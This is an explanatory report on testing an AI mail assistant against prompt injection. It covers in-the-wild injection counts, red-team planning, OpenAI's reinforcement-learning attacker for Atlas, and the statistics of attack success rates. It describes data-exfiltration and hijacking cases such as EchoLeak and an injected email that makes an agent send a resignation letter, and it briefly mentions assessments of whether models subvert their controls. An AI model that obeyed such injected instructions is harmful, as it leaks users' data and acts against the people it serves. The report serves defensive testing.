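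Because the model's output varies, the tester repeats the test many times, perhaps a hundred, with several wordings. Some of the runs should use ordinary emails, since an assistant that refused to summarise anything would otherwise pass. According to Gavish, Google automatically generates new versions of each catalogued attack, keeps some out of the data it uses to train its defences, and runs simulated attacks on Gmail, Docs and other applications with a defence switched on and then off. The difference between the two results is an estimate of how much the defence helps. Gavish reports that attacks on Google's model now succeed less often but gives no figures, so outsiders cannot judge the size of the improvement.

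The company keeps the finished test, along with the fake document, the settings and the results, and runs it again whenever the model, the system prompt, a tool or a permission changes. If the developer replaces the model in May, the company can compare the new results with those from March. Rerunning old tests also reveals incomplete repairs. Microsoft released more than one fix for EchoLeak, and the flaw in Claude for Chrome was still present eight releases after Manifold reported it.

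### How often attacks appear in real traffic

The company would also like to know how likely such an email is. Several groups have counted prompt injections outside the laboratory, but they looked in different places and did not all count the same thing.

The largest academic count of prompt injections covers web pages. In *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026) searched 1.2 billion web addresses from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, for nearly 4,000 known phrases and checked the matches by hand. More than half the matches were harmless, such as tutorials about prompt injection. The researchers confirmed 12,075 injections on 9,676 pages, or about one page in 124,000. The search would have missed any injection that used none of the listed phrases.

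Few of these injections resembled EchoLeak. The researchers collected 15,387 injections, including extra cases from two other search services, and only 13 tried to steal data. Most tried to make AI systems produce nonsense, and thousands came from people protecting their content or trying to detect bots. When the researchers tried injections on 13 models, smaller models that received the page as plain text complied most often, at 8%. The rate fell to about 1% or less when the input included the page's structure.

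Google, which sells both AI assistants and security services, searched the same archive in April 2026 and got similar results. It found mostly pranks, attempts to influence search results and other unsophisticated efforts. Malicious cases rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026, but Google did not publish the starting number, so the increase could be a handful of pages or thousands. In the same month as Google's search, the security company Forcepoint found a more worrying page that contained complete instructions for an AI agent to make a PayPal payment, as Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* reported.

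Email is closer to what the mail assistant faces, and the counts there come from companies that sell email protection. Microsoft (2026) searched its customers' mail for a kind of invisible character that researchers had used to hide instructions from people. The number of matching messages rose from about 21,000 on 8 February 2026 to more than 1.3 million the next day, but Microsoft's researchers read a sample and found no instructions to an AI assistant. About 96% of the matches came from a phishing campaign that had put the characters inside words such as "funding" to get past email filters. If the researchers hadn't read the sample, Microsoft could have reported the increase as a surge in attacks on AI.

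Some malicious emails contain instructions for AI, though often not for an assistant like the company's. Scholten and Filar (2026), in *Adversarial prompt injection payload for evading AI-based detection*, write that almost all the injections they had seen in real mail were meant to persuade AI security tools that a message was harmless. Their employer, Sublime Security, sells email filtering, so it is well placed to notice attacks on filters but perhaps less likely to notice others. One interviewee told IT Brew about "a few dozen" cases in a week in which phishing emails were padded with hidden, innocent text to mislead AI filters. The interviewee had not seen the trick work. Such text contains no instruction, so whether it counts as prompt injection depends on the definition.

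Check Point Research's *AI Security Report 2026* (2026) reports that long malicious prompts increased about fivefold between March and May 2026, to nearly 1% of all the prompts observed. Check Point sells security for AI systems, and its products recorded these prompts. It inferred from the length of the malicious prompts that many were indirect injections, which is plausible, but a user can also type or paste a long jailbreak. A change in Check Point's customers or detection software could also explain some of the increase.

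### What the counts leave out

None of these figures gives the probability that an email to the mail assistant is an attack. Calculating that requires the number of messages such assistants read and the number of those that were malicious. The published studies count web pages, emails or prompts instead, and nobody can convert one of these counts into another.

Even within a single study, the denominator can be unclear. *Measuring AI-to-AI Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Keane, 2026), a master's student's study of Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, reports injections in 18.85% of a first sample and 10.07% of a larger one. Keane attributes the difference to a single agent's activity. But the first sample had 4,209 injections among 47,735 items, which is 8.8%. Either the 18.85% was calculated from a smaller denominator or it is a mistake. If 8.8% is right, the share rose slightly between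 the samples instead of nearly halving.

Many attacks probably never become public. A company that finds a leak may prefer to fix it quietly, and researchers have more reason to study Copilot or ChatGPT than an assistant one firm built for its own staff. Disclosure is also deliberately slow. Other makers of email assistants could not learn from EchoLeak until June 2025, five months after Aim found it, and their own products may have had the same weakness in the meantime.

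Attacks that nobody noticed are even harder to allow for. Microsoft was in the best position to look for exploitation of EchoLeak and reported no known cases, but outsiders cannot check how thoroughly it looked. A victim would have had little to notice, since the leak could look like a broken image in Copilot's answer. With ShadowLeak, the data would have left from OpenAI's servers, so the user's browser and the security software on a company's computers might not have recorded anything. Staff who suspected a leak would have had to ask OpenAI for its records.

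## Red-teaming a system that is already in use

Threat intelligence covers only attacks that somebody has noticed and described. To find others before a criminal does, the company can authorise a red team to attack its mail assistant. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) traces the name to a tabletop war game that the Prussian army adopted in 1812, in which red pieces stood for the enemy. The US National Security Agency pioneered red teams for classified computer systems in the 1980s.

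Few people in AI knew the term "red-teaming" when OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, but less than a year later the hacker conference DEF CON hosted the largest AI red-teaming exercise up to that time. The term spread before people agreed on what it meant. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) surveyed industry cases and research papers and concluded that red-teaming may be useful as a broad label, but presenting it as a cure for every risk comes close to "security theater". A customer therefore learns little from hearing that a company has red-teamed a product, unless the company also explains who attacked it, with what access and for how long.

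### How red-teaming differs from other tests

A benchmark is a fixed set of test cases that produces a score, so a company can use it to compare two models or two versions of the same one. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025), an account by Microsoft staff of the company's own practice, argues that benchmarks measure kinds of harm somebody has already defined. Red-teamers can look for new kinds in the setting where people use the product. The company could run 500 known malicious emails through the mail assistant and get an excellent score without learning that a stranger can also get text to the model through a calendar invitation. Once a red team has found that route, the company can add it to the benchmark.

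A penetration test looks for exploitable flaws in an agreed list of technical components, such as a web server and its login page. A red team usually starts from something an attacker wants and tries any permitted route to it, which may include deceiving an employee. It may also test the defenders. *Security Assurance in the Age of Generative AI*, by Grzelak, Olive and Pande, describes how Google's red teams check whether the staff who detect and respond to attacks notice the simulated ones and can shut them down. A red team at the invented company would have a serious finding before it began an attack, because the mail assistant keeps no record of its tool calls and nobody could investigate what happened. Security firms use both names loosely, so a buyer should judge the work by its scope rather than its title.

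Content-safety testing examines whether a system produces harmful material, such as abuse or dangerous advice, which can happen without an attacker. Microsoft's team tests for this as well as for security, and Bullwinkel and colleagues allow for the tester to play an ordinary user, such as a person in distress who turns to a chatbot. The mail assistant would fail a content test if it wrote an insulting summary, and a security test if it sent the salary list to a stranger. The two tests need different judges because people can reasonably disagree about how a chatbot should answer someone in distress, whereas whether a file has left the company is a question of fact.

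Majumdar and colleagues would object to this division. They regard red-teaming as an exercise in critical thinking that should begin when a system is first proposed and should involve lawyers and managers as well as engineers. In their view, AI companies that only attack what they have already built have missed the original purpose of red-teaming. They are right that testing a finished system cannot replace arguing beforehand about whether to build it. But some of the early questions still make sense after release. For example, a red team can ask whether anyone at the company needs the mail assistant to send messages, and the company can remove that ability if nobody does.

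### Planning an attack on the mail assistant

A red-teaming exercise starts with a threat model. Microsoft's version has five parts: the system under test, the actor the testers imitate, the methods that actor uses, the weakness those methods exploit, and the impact. Bullwinkel and colleagues advise starting with the impact and working backwards, because a team that starts with a favourite technique may spend its time on failures that would harm nobody.

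For the mail assistant, the worst impact might be an outsider obtaining the salary list. The actor is then anyone who can send an email, the method is indirect prompt injection, and the weakness is that the model may obey the email and has permission to open the file. In a second threat model, the actor is an employee who isn't allowed to open the salary list but asks the assistant about it. This attack requires no injection or technical skill, and a team that thought only about hackers could easily overlook it.

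The scope defines what the testers may attack. Majumdar and colleagues distinguish between red-teaming the model and red-teaming the system, and criticize current practice for concentrating on the model. A company that rents its model should focus on the system, since that is the part it can repair. The scope should cover the assistant's software, its search index, its permissions and any people who approve its actions. It should also list what is off limits, such as the private phones of staff.

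Permission is more complicated than for a program running on the company's own computers. The company can authorise attacks on its own software, but the model runs on the developer's servers, and another firm may host the mail. Either service's terms may restrict adversarial testing, and a developer that sees a stream of malicious prompts could suspend the account, which would stop the assistant for everyone. The company should therefore get written consent wherever it is needed before testing begins. The document should name the testers, the accounts they will use, the dates and someone to call if the activity alarms anyone.

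The company also decides how much the testers may see. *AVISE* (Lempinen, Kemppainen and Raesalmi, 2026), a free framework for automating such tests, distinguishes black-box testing, in which the tester sees only inputs and outputs, from white-box testing, in which the tester can also examine the code or internal logic. A black-box test imitates an outside attacker fairly well, but testers spend much of their time discovering things that a patient attacker would learn eventually. If the company is paying testers by the day, it will probably find more weaknesses by giving them the system prompt, the list of tools and the permissions. It can't give them access to the internals of a rented model. The report should record what the testers knew, because an attack that took them two hours with the system prompt might take an outsider weeks.

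### What a live system adds, and what it forbids

The company can attack the assistant its staff use every day or build a replica to attack. A replica is much safer and allows hundreds of attempts without disturbing anyone. Grzelak and colleagues recommend attacking the complete product in simulated environments that closely resemble real use. They argue that testing each component separately misses weaknesses that appear only when the components interact.

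But a replica contains only what its builders remembered to copy. Permissions in a real company accumulate over years. Somebody may have opened the finance folder to all staff for an afternoon in 2019 and never closed it, and a replica built from the official access policy would not include that mistake. The amount of data matters too. An assistant that finds the fake salary list every time in a test folder of ten documents may retrieve something else, or something more damaging, from a collection of two million. Real integrations are even harder to reproduce. The weakness in Claude for Chrome depended on another extension in the same browser, so a tester who installed only Claude's extension would not have found it.

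The same features make careless testing dangerous. A tester who persuades the live assistant to reveal the real salary list has caused the exposure that the exercise was supposed to prevent, without the consent of the colleagues on the list. The team may also plant a malicious document in a real shared folder, and the assistant may retrieve it and act on it a week later while helping an employee who doesn't know about the exercise.

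A sensible compromise is to do most of the testing on a replica, then confirm the important findings with a few attempts on the live system, using fake data. The company can repeat its test with the fake salary list on the real system, using two mailboxes that belong to no employee. This tests the real assistant with its real permissions and connections, but the information has no value. The company can also check the real permissions separately, without an attack, by listing the files the assistant's account can open. This requires only file names, so nobody has to read the files.

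### Success criteria, stopping rules and retests

Before the first attempt, the team should write down what will count as success, or it will be tempted to count every odd reply as a finding. The document theft succeeds if the fake list's unique phrase reaches the outside address. The curious employee succeeds if the assistant reveals anything from a file that the employee cannot open. The defenders need a criterion as well, such as noticing the theft within a day.

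Simple checks can't determine whether some goals have been met, so testers increasingly use another model to judge them. Lempinen and colleagues found that their judging model was right 92% of the time when recognising successful jailbreaks. Grzelak and colleagues add that an attack can pass through the tested model and affect the judge as well. The company should search for a single phrase instead wherever that is enough to determine the result.

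The attempts also have to suit the product. *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies* (Srivastava, Janardhan and Jauhari, 2026) gives the example of a bank's chatbot, where a success rate based on questions unrelated to banking could be misleading.

Stopping rules define when testers must stop testing. On the live mail assistant, they should stop if a real person's data appears, a message goes to an address outside the exercise, or the service slows down for staff. They should then tell the named contact and secure any real data they received, keeping no copies. Someone with the authority to switch off the assistant has to be reachable throughout, since an agent can do more damage while the team tries to reach them.

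The team should also stop if it finds signs of an attack it did not launch. In the Cline case, a series of test posts may have come from the real attacker, and an investigator could easily have mistaken them for a researcher's work. Logging the time and content of every attempt makes this confusion much less likely.

The report should let an engineer repeat each finding, and should describe the path from entry point to harm, the permissions involved and the number of attempts that succeeded. Somebody then has to repair the weaknesses. Majumdar and colleagues write that red-teaming becomes a performance unless it is followed by a cycle of tracking problems, ranking them by risk, mitigating them and checking that the repairs create no new problems.

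A retest should therefore include the original attack, new variations on it and a day's worth of ordinary email. If the company tries to stop the theft by blocking every message that contains the word "salary", the original attack will fail, but the filter will also block legitimate payroll email, and an attacker can write "pay" instead. Srivastava and colleagues recommend repeating the whole exercise when a system's structure changes. Connecting the mail assistant to the calendar for the first time would be such a change.

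### Microsoft's experience with 100 products

By October 2024, Microsoft's AI red team had carried out more than 80 operations on more than 100 products, including models and the applications built on them. The lessons Bullwinkel and colleagues draw from this work are more about ordinary practice than exotic research.

Microsoft's testers found that simple attacks were often enough. Much academic work uses gradients, which measure how a model's output would shift with each small change to its input, and calculating them normally requires access to the model's parameters. The testers could often get the same result by writing to the model in plain language, which is cheaper and doesn't require that access. Criminals have the same reason to prefer this method. Majumdar and colleagues likewise note that real attacks tend to be less sophisticated than those in research papers. This is somewhat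 reassuring for a company with a small budget, because a tester without a doctorate in machine learning can still imitate a likely attacker.

The weak point was sometimes outside the model. One product that processed video relied on an outdated software component with a known flaw, which could have given an attacker access to internal resources. Prompting the model would not have revealed this flaw, so a team made up entirely of prompt writers would probably miss such problems. Red-teaming an AI system therefore includes checking old libraries and passwords.

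Bullwinkel and colleagues do not expect this work to end. They recommend break-fix cycles, repeated rounds in which one group attacks the system and another repairs it, until a successful attack would cost the attacker more than it is worth to them. This standard can be hard to apply because that worth depends on who the attacker is. The salary list might be worth very little to most strangers but a great deal to a competitor who wants to hire the company's engineers, so the company would have to guess who would want it.

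The study is a first-hand account by the people who did the work. It does not report how many weaknesses the team found per product or how many repairs held, so readers cannot check the lessons against the results. It also ends in late 2024, when fewer products could act in a user's mailbox or browser. Its advice to begin with impact probably still holds, because an agent's tools make more kinds of impact possible, but its comparison of human and automated testing is more dated.

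### People and programs as attackers

Srivastava and colleagues, who work for the technology company Infosys, write that manual red-teaming requires skilled people and long preparation, that its results vary between testers, and that few organisations can afford to repeat it often. Infrequent testing is a particular problem for AI systems because their behaviour may change whenever the developer updates the model. Majumdar and colleagues also cite research in which testers experienced psychological harm from reading harmful material and thinking like attackers.

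Programs can repeat an attack for hours. Simple ones send prompts from a stored list, while more advanced ones use a second model to write attacks and revise them based on the answers. Lempinen and colleagues built a test of the second kind from 25 hand-picked conversation templates. One model adapted the attack during the conversation, and another judged the outcome. All nine recent language models they tested were vulnerable to some degree. The test covered only jailbreaks, so it doesn't show whether any of these models would forward a document.

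The available tools have weaknesses. In a comparison, Lempinen and colleagues, who offer a rival product, report that the scanner garak depends heavily on fixed sets of attacks and that Microsoft's PyRIT requires considerable skill in writing prompts. Fixed sets are a particular problem for a live system because a developer may have trained the model on the same public examples. The assistant would then pass the scan but still be vulnerable to reworded attacks.

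For these reasons, Bullwinkel and colleagues recommend using automation to test more cases and relying on people for judgement. A program can try a thousand wordings in several languages, but people have to decide which harms matter, recognise a dangerous answer in a specialist field and notice when odd behaviour might be worth investigating. At the invented company, a person might spend two days discovering that calendar invitations reach the model. A program could then write several hundred versions of the invitation, send them to the replica and repeat this after every update.

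By the end of 2025, OpenAI had built a program that discovered attacks itself, whereas the division of labour described above depends on programs mostly varying attacks that people have already discovered.

### OpenAI's loop for ChatGPT Atlas

ChatGPT Atlas is a web browser with an agent that can read pages, click and type on the user's behalf. The agent constantly reads text written by strangers and can act in any account where the user is logged in. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) explains how the company searches for attacks on this agent and responds to those it finds.

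The attacker is itself a large language model. OpenAI trained it with reinforcement learning, in which a model tries things and gradually becomes more likely to repeat what earns a reward. The attacker earns a reward when the browser agent carries out a harmful task that its user never requested.

The attacker model can test an injection in a simulator before using it in an attack. The simulator works out what the browser agent would do on encountering the text and returns a full trace of the agent's reasoning and actions. The attacker model uses the trace to revise the injection, and can repeat the simulation several times before settling on a final version.

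The trace is far more useful to the attacker than a pass or fail result. Suppose a malicious email fails to trick the mail assistant. Without the trace, the attacker sees only that nothing happened. The trace might show that the assistant opened the salary list, began to write a message and stopped because the outside address looked suspicious. The attacker can then concentrate on that last step in its next attempt. OpenAI does not show these reasoning traces to outsiders, and it counts on this advantage to help its own attacker find weaknesses first.

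When the attacker model discovers a new class of attack that works, OpenAI trains an updated version of the browser agent against it, prioritizing the attacks that currently succeed. This is called adversarial training, and it teaches a model to resist attacks by training it further on them. OpenAI had already shipped one retrained agent to all Atlas users when it described the method on 22 December 2025. It also used the attack traces to change safeguards outside the model, including monitoring and the safety instructions placed in the model's context. The search then starts again with the new agent as its target. OpenAI can also feed techniques that it sees real attackers using into this loop.

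OpenAI gives three reasons for using reinforcement learning:

- **Delayed success.** A harmful task such as sending an email or moving money may take many steps, and the attacker learns only at the end whether it worked. Reinforcement learning suits problems with rare and late rewards.
- **Better models make better attackers.** Because the attacker is a frontier language model, it should improve along with the models it attacks.
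- **Resemblance to human attackers.** A determined person also tries something, sees what happens and adjusts. OpenAI can spend more computing power on the search to imitate more of this persistence.

In OpenAI's demonstration, the attacker model put a malicious email in a user's inbox. When the user later asked the agent to write an out-of-office reply, the agent instead sent the chief executive a resignation letter. OpenAI says most earlier automated tests had produced a particular phrase or a single unwanted tool call, whereas this attacker could lead the agent through harmful tasks of tens or even hundreds of steps. The attacker also found strategies that had not appeared in OpenAI's human red-teaming or in outside reports, which is good evidence that automated attackers can do more than reword human ideas.

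OpenAI's post gives no success rates for the attacker, or for the browser agent before and after retraining. Outsiders therefore know that the loop finds attacks and leads to updates, but not how much safer an update makes the user. A retrained agent might resist the attacks it has seen but fail against others, and only separate tests can show whether it does. The simulator also adds some uncertainty, because an attack that depends on an unusual website or a forgotten permission will not appear unless the simulation includes those details.

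Few organisations could copy the whole loop. OpenAI controls the model, the browser and the updates, so it can find a weakness, retrain the agent and replace it for everyone. The company with the mail assistant rents its model and can't retrain it. It could still use an ordinary language model as the attacker, provide the replica's tool records as a partial trace, and have the attacker revise its attack emails overnight. The company would first have to start recording tool calls. If an attack succeeded, the company could narrow the assistant's permissions or change its own software, and report the weakness to the model's developer.

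### Who should do the testing

An in-house team can see the code, settings and logs, knows which permissions people granted in a hurry, and can retest the system after every update. But it may share the assumptions of the colleagues who built the system, and its manager may not welcome a finding that delays a launch. The company also decides what to publish, so outsiders usually see only some of the findings, as with Microsoft's study and OpenAI's post.

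A bug bounty is a standing offer to pay outsiders who report weaknesses. Participants generally have the same access as any customer, though a few, like the researchers Google invites, see features early. The organisation gets many testers who think in different ways, and it pays only for results. Participants normally accept rules about what they may attack and when they may publish. Rewards also influence what people look for. If a programme pays for leaked data but not for a wrong account number in a summary, few participants will spend much time looking for wrong account numbers.

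Independent researchers have no agreement with the company, so they choose their own targets and can publish when they like. But they see only what an ordinary user sees, and testing a live service without permission may breach its terms or the law. Publishing can prompt a company to act. Cline acted on Adnan Khan's findings only after he made them public. But publication also informs attackers, and the unauthorised release of Cline's program followed soon afterwards.

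Transluce, a non-profit research laboratory, handles this conflict in its *Responsible Disclosure Policy* by giving developers advance notice of security vulnerabilities, which it distinguishes from behavioural flaws. To qualify, a weakness must be clearly undesirable, offer malicious actors real help in causing near-term harm, and have a specific and feasible technical fix. A particular leak such as EchoLeak fits the last condition better than a model's general tendency to obey injected text, which no developer can yet remove. A researcher who applied the definition literally might therefore treat private disclosure of that tendency as less urgent, even though it is the deeper weakness.

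Embedded assessors are outsiders who work inside a developer with access to some of its internal material. In October 2026, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced employee-like access for METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models. In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* described agreements with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. OpenAI's first assessments concentrate on alignment and on safeguards during training and internal use, according to a passage quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026). They will therefore show little about whether a stranger's email can hijack a product. METR's planned assessment of OpenAI's monitors is the closest to a security test, but it concerns what OpenAI's own models might do.

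Access under these agreements varies widely. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes six weeks of access to a handful of models and selected records, and states that this is not comparable to employee-level access. Transluce takes no payment for the work. It controls its own report, but OpenAI may request redactions, and Transluce may not publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six that will spend four months studying whether models try to subvert the controls placed on them. The team may explain publicly what limited its work. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), researchers said that the programme fell far short of what OpenAI had promised.

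The right to explain such limits has proved useful. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, but METR could still publish its main conclusions and tell readers about the redactions. Earlier in the year, METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff required review and approval of the resulting post. Readers can make some allowance for evidence that an assessor says is missing, but it is harder for them to know what to allow for when the company has approved the text.

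Security findings justify some delay in publication. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the principles OpenAI published in September for outside assessors include time to fix problems before publication. Coordinated disclosure works the same way, and in both cases publication can be put off indefinitely if nobody sets a deadline.

| Tester | Usual access | Control over publication |
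|---|---|---|
| In-house team | Code, settings, logs and, at a developer, the model itself | The company decides |
| Bug bounty participant | A customer's access, sometimes with early features | Programme rules, often after a fix |
| Independent researcher | A customer's access | The researcher decides, within the law and any terms accepted |
| Embedded assessor | Selected internal models, records and staff | The assessor writes the report, subject to redactions and delays |

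The laboratories' assessors will not examine one company's mail assistant. The model's developer may test the model thoroughly, but the developer has never seen the company's finance folder. The company could give its own engineers the routine tests and hire outside testers for a week each year, with full access to the replica and a written right to tell the board what they found. It should also publish an address for outside reports and make one person responsible for answering them.

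## What attack success rates show and what they do not

After a week with the replica, the company's outside testers report that 3 of their 300 attacks on the mail assistant succeeded. The attack success rate, the share of attempts in which the attacker reached the goal, is therefore 1%. The testers could have accurately reported the same week's results as 3% or 10%, which the directors might find less reassuring.

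### Choices behind the percentage

Suppose testers made 10 attempts at each of 30 scenarios, where a scenario is one goal pursued by one route, such as stealing the salary list through a calendar invitation, and three of the 300 attempts succeeded. If the successes came in three different scenarios, the assistant failed in 10% of scenarios. If they all came in the same scenario, it failed in about 3%. The rate per attempt is the relevant measure for an attacker who gets a single chance, and the rate per scenario for one who keeps trying. Because the rate per scenario grows with the number of attempts, it means little unless the testers report that number.

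The testers also decide what kind of attacker to imitate. In a fixed test they send attacks written in advance, while in an adaptive test they change their method according to how the system responds. Natanzi and Tang separate attackers who can query a system repeatedly and learn from its answers from those who only control content the system may later read. A stranger who writes to the mail assistant normally controls only the email, and may never find out what happened to it. But one person can do both, for instance by practising on a commercial assistant before sending the finished email to somebody else's.

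A test may cover the model alone or the whole system. Testing only the rented model leaves out any filters and approval steps, which usually makes the attack success rate higher than it would be in the deployed system. It also leaves out the data the assistant can reach, such as a finance folder opened to all staff years ago, so it can make the assistant look safer than it is.

The success rate also depends on what counts as success. If the assistant opens the fake salary list in 120 of the 300 attempts but sends it in only 3, the company should want both figures, 40% for opening the list and 1% for sending it.

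When another model judges the attempts, its mistakes affect the rate. Suppose a judge is right 92% of the time, like the one Lempinen and colleagues used, and errs equally often in both directions. If an attack really succeeds on 1% of attempts, the judge would report a success rate of

0.92 × 1% + 0.08 × 99% ≈ 8.8%

and about nine in ten of the successes it reported would be false. The problem gets worse as real successes become rarer. For a system that resists most attacks, a person should therefore read every apparent success, unless a simple phrase search can settle the result.

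### Repeated attempts and clean results

An attacker rarely has to stop at one email. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, and no attempt affects another, all k attempts fail with probability (1 − p)^k. The chance of at least one success is therefore

1 − (1 − p)^k

At the testers' success rate of 1%, an attacker has about a 10% chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts, about 63% in a hundred and about 95% in three hundred.

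Now suppose the company repairs the assistant and the next 100 attempts all fail. The true rate could still be 1%, since a rate of 1% produces a clean run of 100 about 37% of the time. To find an upper bound, statisticians usually ask how high the rate could be before a result this clean would happen less than 5% of the time. Setting (1 − p)^n equal to 0.05, where n is the number of clean attempts, gives approximately

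p ≈ 3 / n

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. After 100 clean attempts, the upper bound is 3%. The company would need about 3,000 to bring it down to 0.1%.

An attack that succeeds 3% of the time has about a 95% chance of getting through at least once in a hundred emails. A clean test of 100 attempts therefore can't rule out an attack that would almost certainly work on a company that received another hundred. OpenAI added a similar caution about its alignment tests to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), writing that an absence of observed failures "does not establish reliability across settings". (A system card is the document in which a developer publishes the results of testing a model.)

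### Why real attackers do not fit the formulas

Both calculations assume that attempts are independent and that the attacker's method stays the same. Neither assumption is true of most real attacks, and the resulting errors can go in opposite directions.

Repeating similar attacks tends to achieve less than the formula predicts. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that, in a benchmark by the security company Gray Swan, strong attacks on this older Anthropic model succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with a hundred. If the attempts had been independent, the success rate would have been about 38% with ten and 99% with a hundred.

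This is probably because the 4.7% average combines easy targets with very hard ones. Suppose, as an extreme case, that an attack always succeeds in one of 100 scenarios and never in the other 99. The success rate is 1% after one attempt and still 1% after a thousand. The formula would be badly wrong for this system, even though the single-attempt rate was accurate.

A test from Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 shows the same clustering on a small scale. An attacking program made 200 attempts at each of 14 scenarios in which the model operated a computer through its screen. Two of the 2,800 attempts succeeded against Fable 5.1, each in a different scenario. Five succeeded against Claude Opus 5, all in one scenario, whereas five successes scattered at random would have hit about four. Fable 5.1 therefore had a lower attack success rate per attempt, even though attacks succeeded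 in more of its scenarios. Anthropic attributes the difference to noise, which is sensible with so few successful attacks.

An attacker who learns can do much better than the formula predicts, because each failure may raise the chance that the next attempt works. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr et al., 2025) found that defences do far worse in adaptive tests than in fixed ones. AI4I (2026), an Italian institute for industrial AI, got a similar result for jailbreaks. Ready-made disguises for a forbidden request succeeded at most 0.2% of the time, in roughly 50,000 attempts against each model. Nearly all the confirmed jailbreaks came from a program that rewrote its request after each refusal, usually succeeding within one or two revisions. Testing with the disguises alone would have produced excellent results for the same models.

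An attack success rate does not give the number of successful attacks, because that also depends on how many attacks are attempted, and nobody has a good count of those. AI4I warns that even a small success rate produces a steady stream of harmful outputs when a model handles millions of interactions a day, which would be true if the interactions were attacks, but most of them are not.

The upper bound of 3/n has a similar limitation, since it covers only attacks chosen the way the testers chose theirs. A hundred runs of one email give a useful bound on how often that email works, but they provide very little evidence about an email that a better attacker might write.

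Adaptive tests can also be too severe. Anthropic describes its own as deliberately permissive towards the attacker, who trains on the same scenarios used in the test and gets many attempts at each. Real attackers usually don't know how their target is set up, and every extra attempt might expose them. Both points are fair, but how much they matter depends on the product. Anyone can subscribe to a popular assistant and practise on it in private. An outsider can't do that with the company's mail assistant, but repeated attempts on it would carry little risk of detection because it keeps no record of its tool calls.

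### Published figures for recent models

The technology news site VentureBeat observed that an earlier Anthropic system card, unlike other developers' cards, separated prompt injection results by surface, meaning the kind of environment the agent works in. The September 2026 card for Fable 5.1 does the same. The figures below are from this card and are for the model with extended thinking, which means the model writes out its reasoning before it acts.

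| Test of Fable 5.1 | Attacker | Attempts allowed | Success without injection safeguards | Success with them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gray Swan benchmark, 37 scenarios | Fixed attacks from public competitions | 1, 10 or 15 | 0.1%, 0.7% or 1.0% | Not tested |
| Coding, 40 scenarios | Trained program | 200 per scenario | 9.26% of attempts; 31 scenarios | 2.05%; 18 scenarios |
| Coding, the same 40 scenarios | Stronger version of the program | 200 per scenario | 56.87% of attempts; 38 scenarios | 12.80%; 36 scenarios |
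| Computer use, 14 scenarios | Trained program | 200 per scenario | 0.07% of attempts; 2 scenarios | 0.07%; 2 scenarios |
| Browser use, 110 scenarios | Fixed attacks developed on an older model | 10 per scenario | 2.64% of attempts; 10 scenarios | 0%; no scenarios |

This table shows a prompt injection success rate of 0.1% for Fable 5.1 in one test and 57% in another. In the first test, the attacker had a single attempt, using an attack written earlier for other models. In the second, the attacker was a Gray Swan program that had trained at length on the same 40 scenarios used in the test. The program had practised on earlier Claude models but not on Fable 5.1, so 57% is not an upper limit.

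The choice of attacker also changes the ranking of models. Opus 5 looked much safer at coding than Fable 5.1 against the earlier version of the program, whose attacks succeeded 2.68% of the time on Opus 5 and 9.26% on Fable 5.1. Against the stronger version, Opus 5 was the worse of the two, with attacks succeeding 90.93% of the time and at least once in every scenario. A company that had chosen Opus 5 for its resistance to the earlier version would have relied on a result that did not hold against a better-trained attacker.

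Which surface is more vulnerable also varies between results. On Gray Swan's benchmark, after 15 attempts, attacks on Fable 5.1 succeeded more often in computer use (4.1%) than in coding (0.3%), whereas the trained program's attacks succeeded far more often in coding. The results therefore give an operator no general reason to treat either surface as safer.

The safeguards in the coding tests were filters that check what a tool returns before the model acts on it. Against the stronger program, they reduced successful attempts by more than three-quarters, but the number of scenarios in which the attacker succeeded at least once fell only from 38 to 36. The filters would therefore help a great deal against someone who tries once, though they helped very little when the attacker had 200 chances.

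In the browser test, Anthropic also used a classifier that blocks dangerous actions, and none of the 1,100 attempts succeeded. If the attempts were independent, the formula gives an upper bound of about 0.3% per attempt. But there were ten attempts at each of the 110 scenarios, and attempts at the same scenario are unlikely to be independent. Counting each scenario once gives a more cautious bound of about 2.7% of scenarios. Neither bound covers an attacker who designs an attack to get around these safeguards, because the attacks in the test were fixed.

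Some of the results credited to Fable 5.1 belong to other models. Separate classifiers look for dangerous requests about cybersecurity or biology and send them to an older model to answer. In the coding test with the stronger program, about 64% of requests went to Claude Opus 4.8. None of the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered led to a successful attack, which implies a success rate of nearly 90% for the requests Opus 4.8 handled.

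This suggests Fable 5.1 is far more resistant than the 57% implies. But the classifiers controlled which requests reached it and may have sent the most dangerous ones elsewhere, so the 2,826 are not a random sample of the attacks. For a customer, the combined rate is more useful, because an email thief benefits equally whichever model follows the instructions.

### Comparing developers

The Gray Swan benchmark allows some comparison between companies. After 15 attempts, the attack success rate was 1.0% for Fable 5.1 and 9.2% for Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash, the most resistant of the other developers' models. Most of the rest fell between 24% and 53%.

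Gray Swan selected the benchmark's 1,804 attacks because they worked on several models, so the rates do not measure how often an average malicious email would succeed. Models that contestants attacked directly tend to score worse, and Anthropic left those out of its comparison. Gray Swan tested the Claude models without special protection against injection, but with Anthropic's usual classifiers. Anthropic understands that Gray Swan reached the other companies' models through their public services, which may have had extra safeguards. The gap between Claude and the other models is large enough that these differences probably don't explain all of it, but they make its exact size uncertain.

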